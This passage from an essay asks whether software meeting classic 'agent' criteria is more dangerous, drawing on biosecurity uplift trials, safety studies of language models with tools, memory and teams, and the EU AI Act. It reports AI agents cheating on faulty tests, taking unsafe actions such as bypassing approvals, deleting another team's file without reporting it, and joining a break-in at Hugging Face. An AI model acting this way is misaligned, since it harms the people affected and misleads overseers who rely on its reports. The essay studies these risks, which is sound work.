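Nearly everyone had a correct plan on the original count and most failed at the lab work, but on the revised count about half never had a workable plan, often after a model gave them incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in general, in which case 41 per cent is too high for the group as a whole.

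This matters for the future because better models can correct bad advice more easily than they can teach manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and coped better with badly written questions. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. They rely on their combined laboratory experience, about 60 years, which is relevant but is not a measurement. The trial offers them some support, since more than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells, which its designers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

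Safeguards don't explain the difference. The laboratory group gained little even though its models had no safety classifiers. In the computer-based study the safeguards were on, but about 90 per cent of the participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards.

### Trials of newer models

Both studies tested models from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. No published laboratory trial of comparable size appears to have tested 2026 models, so the best later evidence is about plans rather than laboratory work.

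Anthropic (2026) asked biology PhD graduates to construct scenarios for a biological catastrophe with help from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. Every participant's plan had critical shortcomings, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have. In a separate trial, participants did better with this model than with earlier ones at writing a protocol for a difficult virus already described in print. The company found it hard to be confident whether the model gave people with only a basic technical background significant help towards a known weapon. It judged the risk to be very low but not negligible with its safeguards in place. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though it had little to gain by exaggerating the danger.

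The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another AI company, Reflection, describes a smaller trial. Novices wrote plans with either a pre-release version of Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The trial did not compare either model with the internet, and its result was not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

All this is evidence of a hazard, but none of it documents an actual injury. The payroll and benefits programs, which hurt hundreds of thousands of people, are therefore stronger counterexamples to the claim that only agents are dangerous. One-shot models still matter because they could contribute to far worse harm than payroll errors.

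### Were the models really one-shot?

Sending a model 23 prompts a day for eight weeks isn't one-shot use. Participants in the computer-based study could also spend hours questioning several models and comparing the replies. They had access to Gemini Deep Research too, a Google system that isn't one-shot because it searches the internet before writing a report.

This objection is right about the uplift figures. The rise from 5 to over 17 per cent measures what people gained from conversations, and we can't tell how much they would have gained from a single reply. A conversation also meets more of the agent criteria than a single reply does. Each reply becomes part of the next input and influences what the user types, so the model's output affects its later input. People dispute whether a conversation counts as running over time, because the model does nothing between messages. The model still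 lacks initiative, since it only responds when the user sends a message.

But the computer-based study also included something close to a true one-shot test. Zhang and colleagues tested the models alone by giving them each written question without worked examples and marking the answer. On several sets of hard questions, these single replies scored higher than the answers novices worked out with help from such models. MegaSyn's list also came from a single run.

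The objection is still partly valid here, because answering a test question correctly is far from producing a finished weapon. Anthropic mainly studies whether models can help people through long, failure-prone processes, rather than what it calls "single prompt-and-response" threats. If most of the danger comes from help with those long processes, a model that answers only once is less hazardous than the same model in a conversation.

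### The person and the model as one agent

A person who tries out the advice and comes back with the results supplies the persistence that the model lacks, so the agent may be the person and the model together. Zhang and colleagues write of the "unified" capabilities of a person using a model. The pair passes all nine items, so someone who believes that only agents are dangerous could say that the dangerous system here is an agent.

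Testing a model without human users is a poor way to measure this hazard, because the models' own scores would often have overstated what novices achieved with them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

The objection doesn't adequately defend the agent criteria, because the person was already an agent. A novice with a search engine also meets all nine items. Everyone in the computer-based study was a full agent under any of the classic definitions, yet their accuracy was about 5 per cent without models and over 17 per cent with them. The criteria can't explain this difference because people met them equally in both cases.

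Treating the model and its user together as the agent also makes the claim that only agents are dangerous almost impossible to refute. Every tool has a user, so a carpenter with a hammer would also be an agent, as would the Phoenix pay system with its advisors. A definition that covers any object someone uses can't separate agents from ordinary programs.

Unlike a hammer, a model can suggest what to do next. Zhang and colleagues found that participants generally deferred to the models' suggestions, and that those who deferred more tended to score higher. A person who follows such suggestions still chooses the goal and does the physical work, but does little of the planning. If developers give the same models tools and let them keep working, software can also supply the persistence that would otherwise come from the person.

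## Whether meeting the criteria makes harm more likely

Developers can turn a one-shot model into an agent by giving it tools, a memory and other agents to work with. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether this also makes the model more dangerous. Their tests are better evidence on this question than the older cases.

### The cases in one table

The table gives each system's overall result under the two definitions, with one clear fail on any item counting as a fail.

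| System | Franklin–Graesser definition | Weak notion | Harm or hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Pass | Fail | Very little |
| Herbert and Genghis | Pass | Fail | None reported |
| MCAS | Pass; disputed with a broken sensor | Fail | 346 deaths in two crashes |
| Maxims | Pass | Pass | Little; mistakes affected one person's mail |
| BargainFinder and ShopBot | Disputed | Disputed | Little |
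| Morris worm | Pass | Disputed | Perhaps 1,000 to 6,000 computers infected |
| Social media recommender, whole service | Pass | Disputed | A negligence verdict, under appeal; small shifts in political opinion |
| Social media recommender, one request | Fail | Fail | Not known separately from the service |
| E-mini selling algorithm | Pass | Disputed | A part in the 2010 crash |
| High-frequency trading programs | Pass | Disputed | A part in the 2010 crash |
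| Power Peg | Disputed | Disputed | A loss of more than $460 million |
| Phoenix pay run | Fail | Fail | Wrong pay for tens of thousands of people |
| Robodebt calculation | Fail | Fail | A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts |
| Language model, one reply | Fail | Fail | Hazard: possible help with biological weapons |
| Drug-design model, one run | Fail | Fail | Hazard: a list of possible poisons |

At face value, the agents in the table look safer than the other programs. Four systems clearly fail Franklin and Graesser's definition, leaving aside the single ranking request, and all four did harm or are hazardous. Nine systems pass it, counting MCAS, and four of those (the thermostat, Herbert, Genghis and Maxims) did little or no harm. Maxims is also the only system that clearly passes the weak notion.

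This pattern comes from the choice of cases. The thermostat is in the table because it is a harmless agent, and Robodebt is there because it is a harmful program that isn't an agent. Payroll programs that pay everyone correctly and spell checkers that run on request are rarely investigated, though such programs are far more common than ones like Robodebt. To find out how often agents and non-agents are dangerous, we would need to count ordinary systems too.

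### How a real risk factor can be a poor screen

Suppose someone had made a complete inventory of 1,000 systems, scored each against the criteria and found out which were dangerous. The numbers are invented.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the criteria | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Fails the criteria | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| All systems | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

In this inventory, systems that meet the criteria are twice as likely to be dangerous as those that fail them (10 per cent compared with 5 per cent).

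Suppose a regulator inspects only the systems that meet the criteria. The inspectors visit 200 systems and find 20 dangerous ones, so 90 per cent of their alarms are false. They miss the other 40 dangerous systems, which are two thirds of the total. Using the criteria is still better than choosing at random, because 200 randomly chosen systems would include only 12 dangerous ones on average. Whether the false alarms matter depends on what an inspection costs, but cheaper inspections would not find the 40 dangerous systems that fail the criteria.

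The screen misses so many because most systems fail the criteria. If passing makes a system r times as likely to be dangerous, and a fifth of all systems pass, then the share of dangerous systems that the regulator catches is

0.2r / (0.2r + 0.8) = r / (r + 4).

With r = 2 this is one third. To catch 90 per cent of the dangerous systems, r would have to be 36.

Even a real inventory of systems would leave it uncertain whether meeting the criteria causes harm, because the systems that meet them may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, MCAS controlled part of an airliner, and no definition of an agent requires that. Experiments can reduce this problem by keeping the model the same and changing what surrounds it.

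### Adding tools

A model with tools clearly meets the criterion of acting on its environment, because it can send a payment or change a record itself. People disagree about whether a model that only writes text meets it.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests under five conditions. The table shows how often three of the models refused in four of those conditions.

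| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| Encouraged to use tools, but given none | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Given tools, but told to answer in words | 55.1% | 81.1% | 87.1% |
| Given tools and told to use them | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% |

Encouraging a model to behave like an agent had no consistent effect on refusals, but giving it tools reduced them in all eight models, even when the instructions told it to answer in words. Refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points between ordinary chat and the last condition, depending on the model. The models' internal calculations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but with tools present, a request had to register as more harmful before the model refused it.

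The two kinds of refusal are not perfectly comparable. In the chat conditions, another model judged whether the reply was a refusal, while in the tool conditions the researchers checked whether the model had called the relevant tools.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 per cent led to an unsafe action, such as bypassing a required approval, when the same model had tools. The prompts for models with tools also named the tools to use, so access to tools was not the only difference.

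Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it used a tool on only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and every use was unsafe. Safety reminders in the instructions helped some models much more than others. With neutral instructions, Gemma 3 took an unsafe action on 25 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat, and reminders cut this to 3 per cent. For Qwen3, the rate fell from 63 to 39 per cent. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had already found a similar gap between refusals and actions in six leading models, including 219 cases in which a model refused in words but still attempted a forbidden action despite safety reminders.

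These results support a link between acting and danger, but they don't fit the classic definitions very well. Gupta and colleagues deliberately gave their models no planning system or memory. A model that receives a request, makes one tool call and stops fails Franklin and Graesser's test of running over time, and it shows no initiative. Much of the extra hazard therefore appeared in systems that were not agents under either definition.

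### Adding memory and more steps

Memory brings a system closer to Franklin and Graesser's definition, because an agent that writes notes in one session and reads them in the next changes what it later senses.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested what such notes do to the same model's behaviour:

1. A Claude model did a small coding chore, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file.
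2. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking.
3. The model finished the job and wrote a note for future sessions.
4. In a new session, the model faced a simulated task with much higher stakes, either with the note or without it.

These 300 high-stakes tasks came from coding and everyday life. In each, the model could have discovered a problem by running a check, or found a reason to ask the user before going ahead. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if the model skipped this precaution. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1 per cent of the time. With notes, the rate was between 66 and 81 per cent for Sonnet and between 35 and 58 per cent for Opus, depending on the type of task.

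The models' notes caused part of the problem, since 93 per cent of the 599 notes recorded broader permission than the user had given. But models that received the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note still acted unsafely in 10 to 60 per cent of cases.

In a related experiment on cheating, models first did maintenance work in which updating an outdated test was correct. They then got programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. Notes from the maintenance work raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent but barely changed Claude Fable 5's.

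Memory is not necessarily harmful. The notes in the first experiment came from users who had asked the model not to check with them, and a note telling it always to check large payments might have had the opposite effect. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing ordinary memory. Its office assistants accumulated routine correspondence, some of it from real mailboxes at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

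Al-Tawaha and colleagues first let an assistant work through a mailbox, and its violations piled up over time. An assistant without memory showed the same pattern, because the mail grew more sensitive as Enron approached collapse. They therefore paused the build-up of memory at several points and gave the assistant the same set of requests each time, with and without its memory. Violations caused by memory became more common as the memory grew. In one hypothetical example, an assistant at a medical practice answers a diabetic patient's question with details from another diabetic patient's records.

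The measure counts a case only if the assistant with memory made a mistake and the one without it did not. It leaves out cases in which memory prevented a mistake, so the upward trend is better evidence than the rate being above zero.

There is less evidence about the effect of letting a system take more steps. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025) names multi-step action as one of three reasons why web-browsing agents are easier to misuse than the models inside them. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, suggests that this may happen because the original harmful request becomes a smaller part of the model's input as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer partly restored refusals, even though the system kept its tools and took just as many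 steps.

### Adding other agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. In one task, both had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient.

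It could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 patients in the test had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 people, so the lowest possible average cost was

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to decide which goal to give up. A second task, with a similar conflict, was to build a news recommender that attracted readers without promoting misinformation. The table shows how much worse the teams did on the safety goal than a single agent did.

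| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About −5 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About −1 point | −12 to −17 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of these models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so testing a team on one task is a poor way to predict how it will do on another.

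Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to fix it if they saw that it was missing patients. On average across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team did. Once the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

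Social ability is a poor explanation for the teams' results, because the programmers in the basic team could not message one another. Giving everyone a group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. A team with this arrangement meets the agent criteria just as fully as one without it. All five models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

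*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested communication more directly, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and was told not to write code just to get past that test.

Seven per cent of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to the team instructions rather than to having teammates. Only those instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence added to their instructions, 30 out of 68 single agents cheated, while only 4 out of 68 agents cheated after Vaid removed it from the team instructions.

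Seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted had a much stronger effect, and 94 per cent of agents that saw one cheated too. Without such an example, team size mattered little. Only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty record. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Communication could also reduce cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. A team that passes on cheats and a team that passes on warnings would score the same on a measure of social ability.

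### Agents with the same marks

On balance, these experiments suggest that giving a language model more of an agent's properties often makes it more dangerous. We can't use them to estimate how much the danger increases in ordinary use, because researchers tend to choose tasks where they expect trouble, and the unsafe actions took place in test environments.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched in cybersecurity experiments took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These agents pass all nine items. Like the Morris worm, they are dangerous agents, which supports the link between agency and danger. But the agents that stayed out of the attack were the same kind of system, so the criteria can't explain why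 some joined and others didn't.

The same problem appears when we compare models that all run as agents. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

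Cheating here includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion. This closely resembles the file-deletion accident that Weld and Etzioni imagined in 1994.

The highest cheating rate in these tests is nearly 80 times the lowest, though not every cheat would do serious damage and 25 scenarios can't represent all the work people give to agents. All of these systems take in information, act on it and continue towards a goal, so they meet the classic criteria about equally well. A regulator who asked only whether a product was an agent would treat GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash alike.

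## Properties that explain the harm better

A thermostat and MCAS, the automatic function involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, score the same on the agent criteria, so other properties must explain the difference in harm. The obvious candidates are a system's reach, capability and speed, the number of people it affects, a gap between its measured target and what people want, and how easily somebody can notice and undo a mistake.

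Anyone who picks properties after looking at the cases will find some that fit. A fairer test is to look for cases that a property fails to explain, and each of the six properties has at least one.

### Reach and the number of people affected

Reach means everything a system's outputs can change, either directly or through people who act on them. It explains the difference in harm between the thermostat and MCAS better than the 1990s definitions do, because the thermostat switches a heater and MCAS moves part of an airliner's tail. Reach also covers one-shot models. A reply about virology changes nothing by itself, but a reader might act on it.

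Reach limits how much damage a failure can do but doesn't affect how likely the failure is. All eight servers of Knight Capital's order router could send orders to the same exchanges, but only one malfunctioned when the market opened, so reach doesn't explain the failure.

The number of people affected explains why Robodebt was worse than a careless official. An official who averaged one person's income by mistake would have created one false debt, while the scheme created debts for more than 400,000 people. But Phoenix paid tens of thousands of people wrongly and MCAS killed 346, and hardly anyone would call Phoenix worse. Explaining harm by the number of victims may also be circular, because counting them afterwards measures the harm and doesn't predict it. Counting everyone exposed beforehand avoids this problem, but it would rank a popular spell checker among the most dangerous systems.

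### Capability and speed

Capability explains part of the hazard from language models. Novices did better on computer-based biology tasks because the models supplied knowledge the novices lacked, and a weaker model would presumably have helped them less.

Capability doesn't explain Robodebt, whose central step was dividing a person's annual income by 26. A more capable program might have done less harm, for example by comparing that average with the income the person had reported at the time. More capable models don't always behave worse either, as the mixed results for teams of Claude agents showed.

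Speed explains Knight's loss. If a fault does damage at a steady rate r and somebody stops it after time t, the total damage is

D = r × t.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts over about four years and four months, an average of roughly A$760 a minute. Knight's losses grew more than 10,000 times as fast, but Robodebt's total was larger because it ran for so much longer. Speed therefore matters mainly relative to the time people need to notice a fault and stop it.

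### Wrong targets and slow corrections

A system can perfectly pursue a numerical target that is a poor measure of what people want. The feed ranker used replies as a sign of enjoyment, and the E-mini algorithm used trading volume as a sign of willing buyers, but both were poor signs. Crook's idea of an adversarial system covers cases where the measured target works against a user's own long-term goals.

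This property doesn't explain the danger of MegaSyn, the drug-design program that listed possible poisons. Its operators had asked for toxic molecules, so the target matched their wishes. To cover misuse, the property would have to specify whose wishes count.

Robodebt did harm and Maxims didn't because Robodebt's mistakes were harder to correct. A Maxims user could move a misfiled message back in seconds, whereas a person with a false debt might need payslips from five years earlier. Harm that builds up slowly is especially hard to notice. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. A tenant could hardly have detected the algorithm's effect from one rent increase.

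Errors that victims notice can still be hard to undo if only an overloaded office can fix them, as happened with Phoenix. Employees often noticed an error on payday, and the government could in principle correct it by paying the difference, but many people waited more than a year.

The definition of risk in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, helps explain why every candidate property fails in some cases. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Reach, speed and slow correction mostly affect severity, while a wrong target mostly affects probability.

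Suppose one program has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, does $1,000 of damage an hour when it fails, and takes two hours to stop. Its expected damage is 0.01 × $1,000 × 2 = $20 a year. Another program has only a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a year, but it does $1 million of damage an hour and takes a day to stop. Its expected damage is 0.001 × $1,000,000 × 24 = $24,000 a year. In this invented example, the more reliable program is 1,200 times as dangerous.

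### Four characteristics that come in degrees

Chan and colleagues wanted to anticipate harm from systems that were becoming more like agents. They declined to define an agent. Instead they named four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification** is how far the system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how.
- **Directness of impact** is how far its actions affect the world without a person stepping in between.
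- **Goal-directedness** is how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is how far its designers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or to make predictions far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. Someone with a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write the review. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and finds and summarises the papers itself.

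Chan and colleagues don't rate the systems in the table, so the ratings are only a rough application of their definitions.

| Characteristic | Thermostat | Feed ranker | One-shot language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low, because a fixed rule settles every action | High, because the network learns how to predict responses | High, because a prompt often sets a task without a method |
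| Directness of impact | High | Fairly high, because nobody approves each ranking | Low, because a person has to act on the reply |
| Goal-directedness | High | High | Moderate |
| Long-term planning | None | Low, unless it learns to maximise future watch time | Low to moderate, because a reply can contain a long plan but the model takes no later steps |

This improves on the 1990s criteria. The thermostat and the whole recommender service both meet Franklin and Graesser's definition, but they differ in underspecification. That difference matters because engineers can read the thermostat's rule and predict what it will do, but they can't do this with a large neural network. Long-term planning is another worry with recommenders. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that a recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to change its users' preferences, since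 that is one way to raise its score.

Directness of impact also fits the experiments with tools, in which models became more dangerous once they could act directly, even if they didn't keep running.

Other errors remain. MCAS gets the same four ratings as the thermostat. The Robodebt calculation had a fixed rule and no planning, so it would score well below a feed ranker despite the damage it did. A one-shot model scores low on directness, although the worry about biological weapons is that a person might act on its answer.

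The characteristics also don't give an overall ranking. The thermostat ranks higher than the language model on directness and goal-directedness but lower on underspecification and planning. Which is more of an agent depends on how much weight we give each characteristic, and Chan and colleagues don't assign weights.

They consider many factory robots highly autonomous but not agents, because the robots stay inside a factory and affect only the product they are making. That reason is about reach, which isn't one of the four characteristics, so the list seems to be missing a property.

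Chan and colleagues could fairly answer some of this. They distinguish agency from bugs, so they didn't set out to explain cases like Power Peg, a program that lost its counter. They also accept that simpler decision-making software does widespread harm, and they meant their characteristics to describe only one source of danger.

### Moving the boundary

In many of these cases, whether the system counts as an agent depends on whether it is defined to include parts of its surroundings, such as the process that retrains a feed ranker or the person who uses a one-shot model.

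A similar enlargement is available for almost any program:

1. Take a program that runs once and stops, such as a pay calculation.
2. Somebody or something starts it, uses the result, and later starts it again with new input.
3. Count that person, timer or retraining process as part of the system.
4. The larger system now keeps running. If the earlier results influence the later input, it also affects what it senses, and it gets an agenda from whoever or whatever runs it.

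Whether a system meets the agent criteria can also depend on how narrowly we define the system. A thermostat meets them as a device that runs all winter. But a single use of its rule takes in a temperature and the heater's state, returns "on" or "off", and stops, and that calculation fails the criteria for the same reasons a pay run does.

Drawing a wider boundary around a system doesn't always make it pass an agent test. The E-mini selling algorithm passes Franklin and Graesser's tests, but the market around it fails them because the market has no agenda of its own. Whether something is an agent therefore depends on both the machine and where we draw the boundary.

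Always drawing the larger boundary would preserve the claim that only agents are dangerous, but it has the same drawback as counting a model and its user as one agent. Even payroll programs that pay people correctly would qualify as agents, so the claim would be useless for deciding which programs to inspect.

A better defence is to fix the system's boundary before looking at the harm. We might include everything one operator runs that works without a person's decision at each step. A recommender's automatic retraining would then be inside the system, while pay advisors and people who question chatbots would be outside it. This reasonable rule makes the definitions usable again, but it also brings back the counterexamples, because the Phoenix and Robodebt calculations fail the agent criteria under it.

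Regulators can draw boundaries without mentioning agency. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat several AI systems, including groups of AI agents, as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This stops a company from escaping the rules by splitting a product into parts that each look minor. Procedural functions stay outside the boundary if they are genuinely separable and don't materially influence how anyone examines the individual's case. Because the boundary depends on the decision that affects a person, redescribing the software doesn't change it.

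### Agency as something people attribute

If the verdict depends so much on where we draw the line, agency may not be a property of machines at all. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) draws on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social situations. On this view, it makes no sense to say, as Chan and colleagues do, that a model has more agency than last year's model.

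Their account has two parts, both taken from the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman. *Flexibility* is the ability to control behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. *Accountability* concerns how others respond to the agent, including whether they praise or blame it and whether they regard it as having rights and duties. An employee who deletes a shared file may have to explain the deletion to colleagues and fix the problem. If a script deletes the file, nobody expects this of the script, though they might expect it of the script's owner.

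Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions from the 1990s, including Franklin and Graesser's and Wooldridge and Jennings's. All six involved controlling and designing behaviour. Only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any accountability, which was an expectation that agents return favours.

They think this omission matters in practice, because a company that persuades the public its software acts for itself may be able to shift blame to the software when something goes wrong. They warn of "agency washing", in which a company avoids liability for what its AI agents do, particularly if the law were to treat those agents as legal persons. They would prefer licensing that makes somebody answerable, as in California, which has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate.

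The risk is plausible, but the older cases give it limited support. The Morris worm is an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, but the court still convicted Morris. The department responsible for Phoenix could blame staff elsewhere without anyone calling the program an agent.

Both sides cite research in which people still hold humans responsible. Chan and colleagues mention a survey about fictional robots in which respondents mostly held the developers morally responsible. Timaite and Castelle cite experiments suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people become more likely to look for a human to blame. These findings offer some reassurance about public opinion, but less about courts, where companies can pay lawyers to argue that humans are not responsible.

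People who measure agency by degrees can reply that they have already separated it from responsibility. Chan and colleagues state that attributing agency to a system does not shift moral responsibility onto it. They compare developers with employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee has agency. They use the word "agency" partly to oppose the idea that developers fully control what their systems do, and they worry that people who dismiss agency as a myth won't notice when they are handing over control.

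Another reply is that we can measure the characteristics without settling what agency is. If a program sends 100 payments and a person approves five of them, 95 went out without approval, whatever the program's social standing. A sociologist can object to calling this figure a measure of agency, but an auditor could still use it.

The reply doesn't answer everything Timaite and Castelle say, because marketing departments can still ignore a careful distinction made in a research paper. How people regard a system may also change how much harm it does. If Crook is right that people are more careful once they recognise an agent, attributing agency to a recommender could protect its users. This could reduce harm that depends on users' habits, but it wouldn't have helped the passengers on Lion Air Flight 610.

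### Rules for agents and rules for uses

A legislature deciding which software needs special checks could write a rule for agents, for particular uses, or for models above some level of capability. The EU's AI Act combines rules based on use and capability. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

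The Act first defines an AI system as a machine that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The system may learn after its release but doesn't have to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) set a low bar for autonomy, although the definition sounds rather like a description of an agent. A system that waits for a person to supply its input still qualifies if it produces the output by itself. It doesn't need to take initiative or run continuously. The harder requirement is inference, which excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Spam filters and language models therefore count as AI systems, while a database that sorts customers does not. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the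 EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

Most AI systems face no duties under the Act. European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk** covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation.
- **High risk** covers certain safety components of products, and listed uses such as sorting job applications or scoring exams.
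- **Limited risk** brings duties of transparency.
- **Minimal or no risk** brings no duties under the Act.

The listed uses fall into eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The European Commission published draft guidelines on them in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Under the draft, a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls within a listed use, and human involvement can't change that. A provider can claim an exemption for certain tasks, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory one, unless the system profiles people, but it can't get one just by adding a person to approve the results.

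A rule that applies only to agents would be easier to avoid. A company could reduce its program's autonomy by having an employee click "approve" on every decision, or remove its initiative by having somebody start it each morning. Neither change would necessarily improve the decisions.

The table applies three rules to cases from earlier sections, assuming each case arose in the EU with all parts of the Act in force. The middle column applies the Act's list of high-risk uses to any software, AI or not.

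| Case | Franklin–Graesser agents | High-risk uses, any software | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Maxims | Covered | Not covered | An AI system, but not high-risk |
| MCAS | Covered; disputed with a broken sensor | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Social media recommender, whole service | Covered | Not covered | An AI system, but probably not high-risk |
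| E-mini selling algorithm | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Phoenix pay run | Not covered | Disputed | Probably not covered |
| Robodebt calculation | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Language model, one reply | Not covered | Depends on its purpose | Covered if the model is among the most advanced |
| Drug-design model, one run | Not covered | Not covered | An AI system, but not high-risk |

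The agent rule includes two harmless systems and misses both government programs. A rule based on the weak notion of agency would give even stranger results, since Maxims is the only system in the older cases that clearly fits that notion.

Robodebt shows the difference between the other two rules. The Act's list, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes AI systems that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" essential benefits, which closely describes what the Australian scheme did. But dividing a year's income by 26 involves no inference, so the program probably wouldn't count as AI and would fall outside the Act. A machine-learning replacement that made half as many mistakes would be classed as high-risk.

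People also disagree about programs somewhat more complicated than Robodebt. The Commission's guidelines exclude some uses of long-established methods from the Act's definition of an AI system. These methods include logistic regression, a statistical formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the Act covers such a formula when it helps decide who receives benefits. That position fits the evidence on harm better, because losing a benefit is no less harmful when the formula is simple.

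For benefits, the use rule distinguishes between systems by what they decide. In the European Commission's examples, a system that decides whether to grant a benefit is high-risk, but one that only recommends which office should assess an application is not.

A list of uses can leave out dangerous ones. Trading isn't one of the eight areas, so the list would not have covered Knight Capital or the selling algorithm in the 2010 crash. The SEC's rule on brokers' controls applied to Knight whether or not Power Peg was an agent, but Knight's controls were inadequate.

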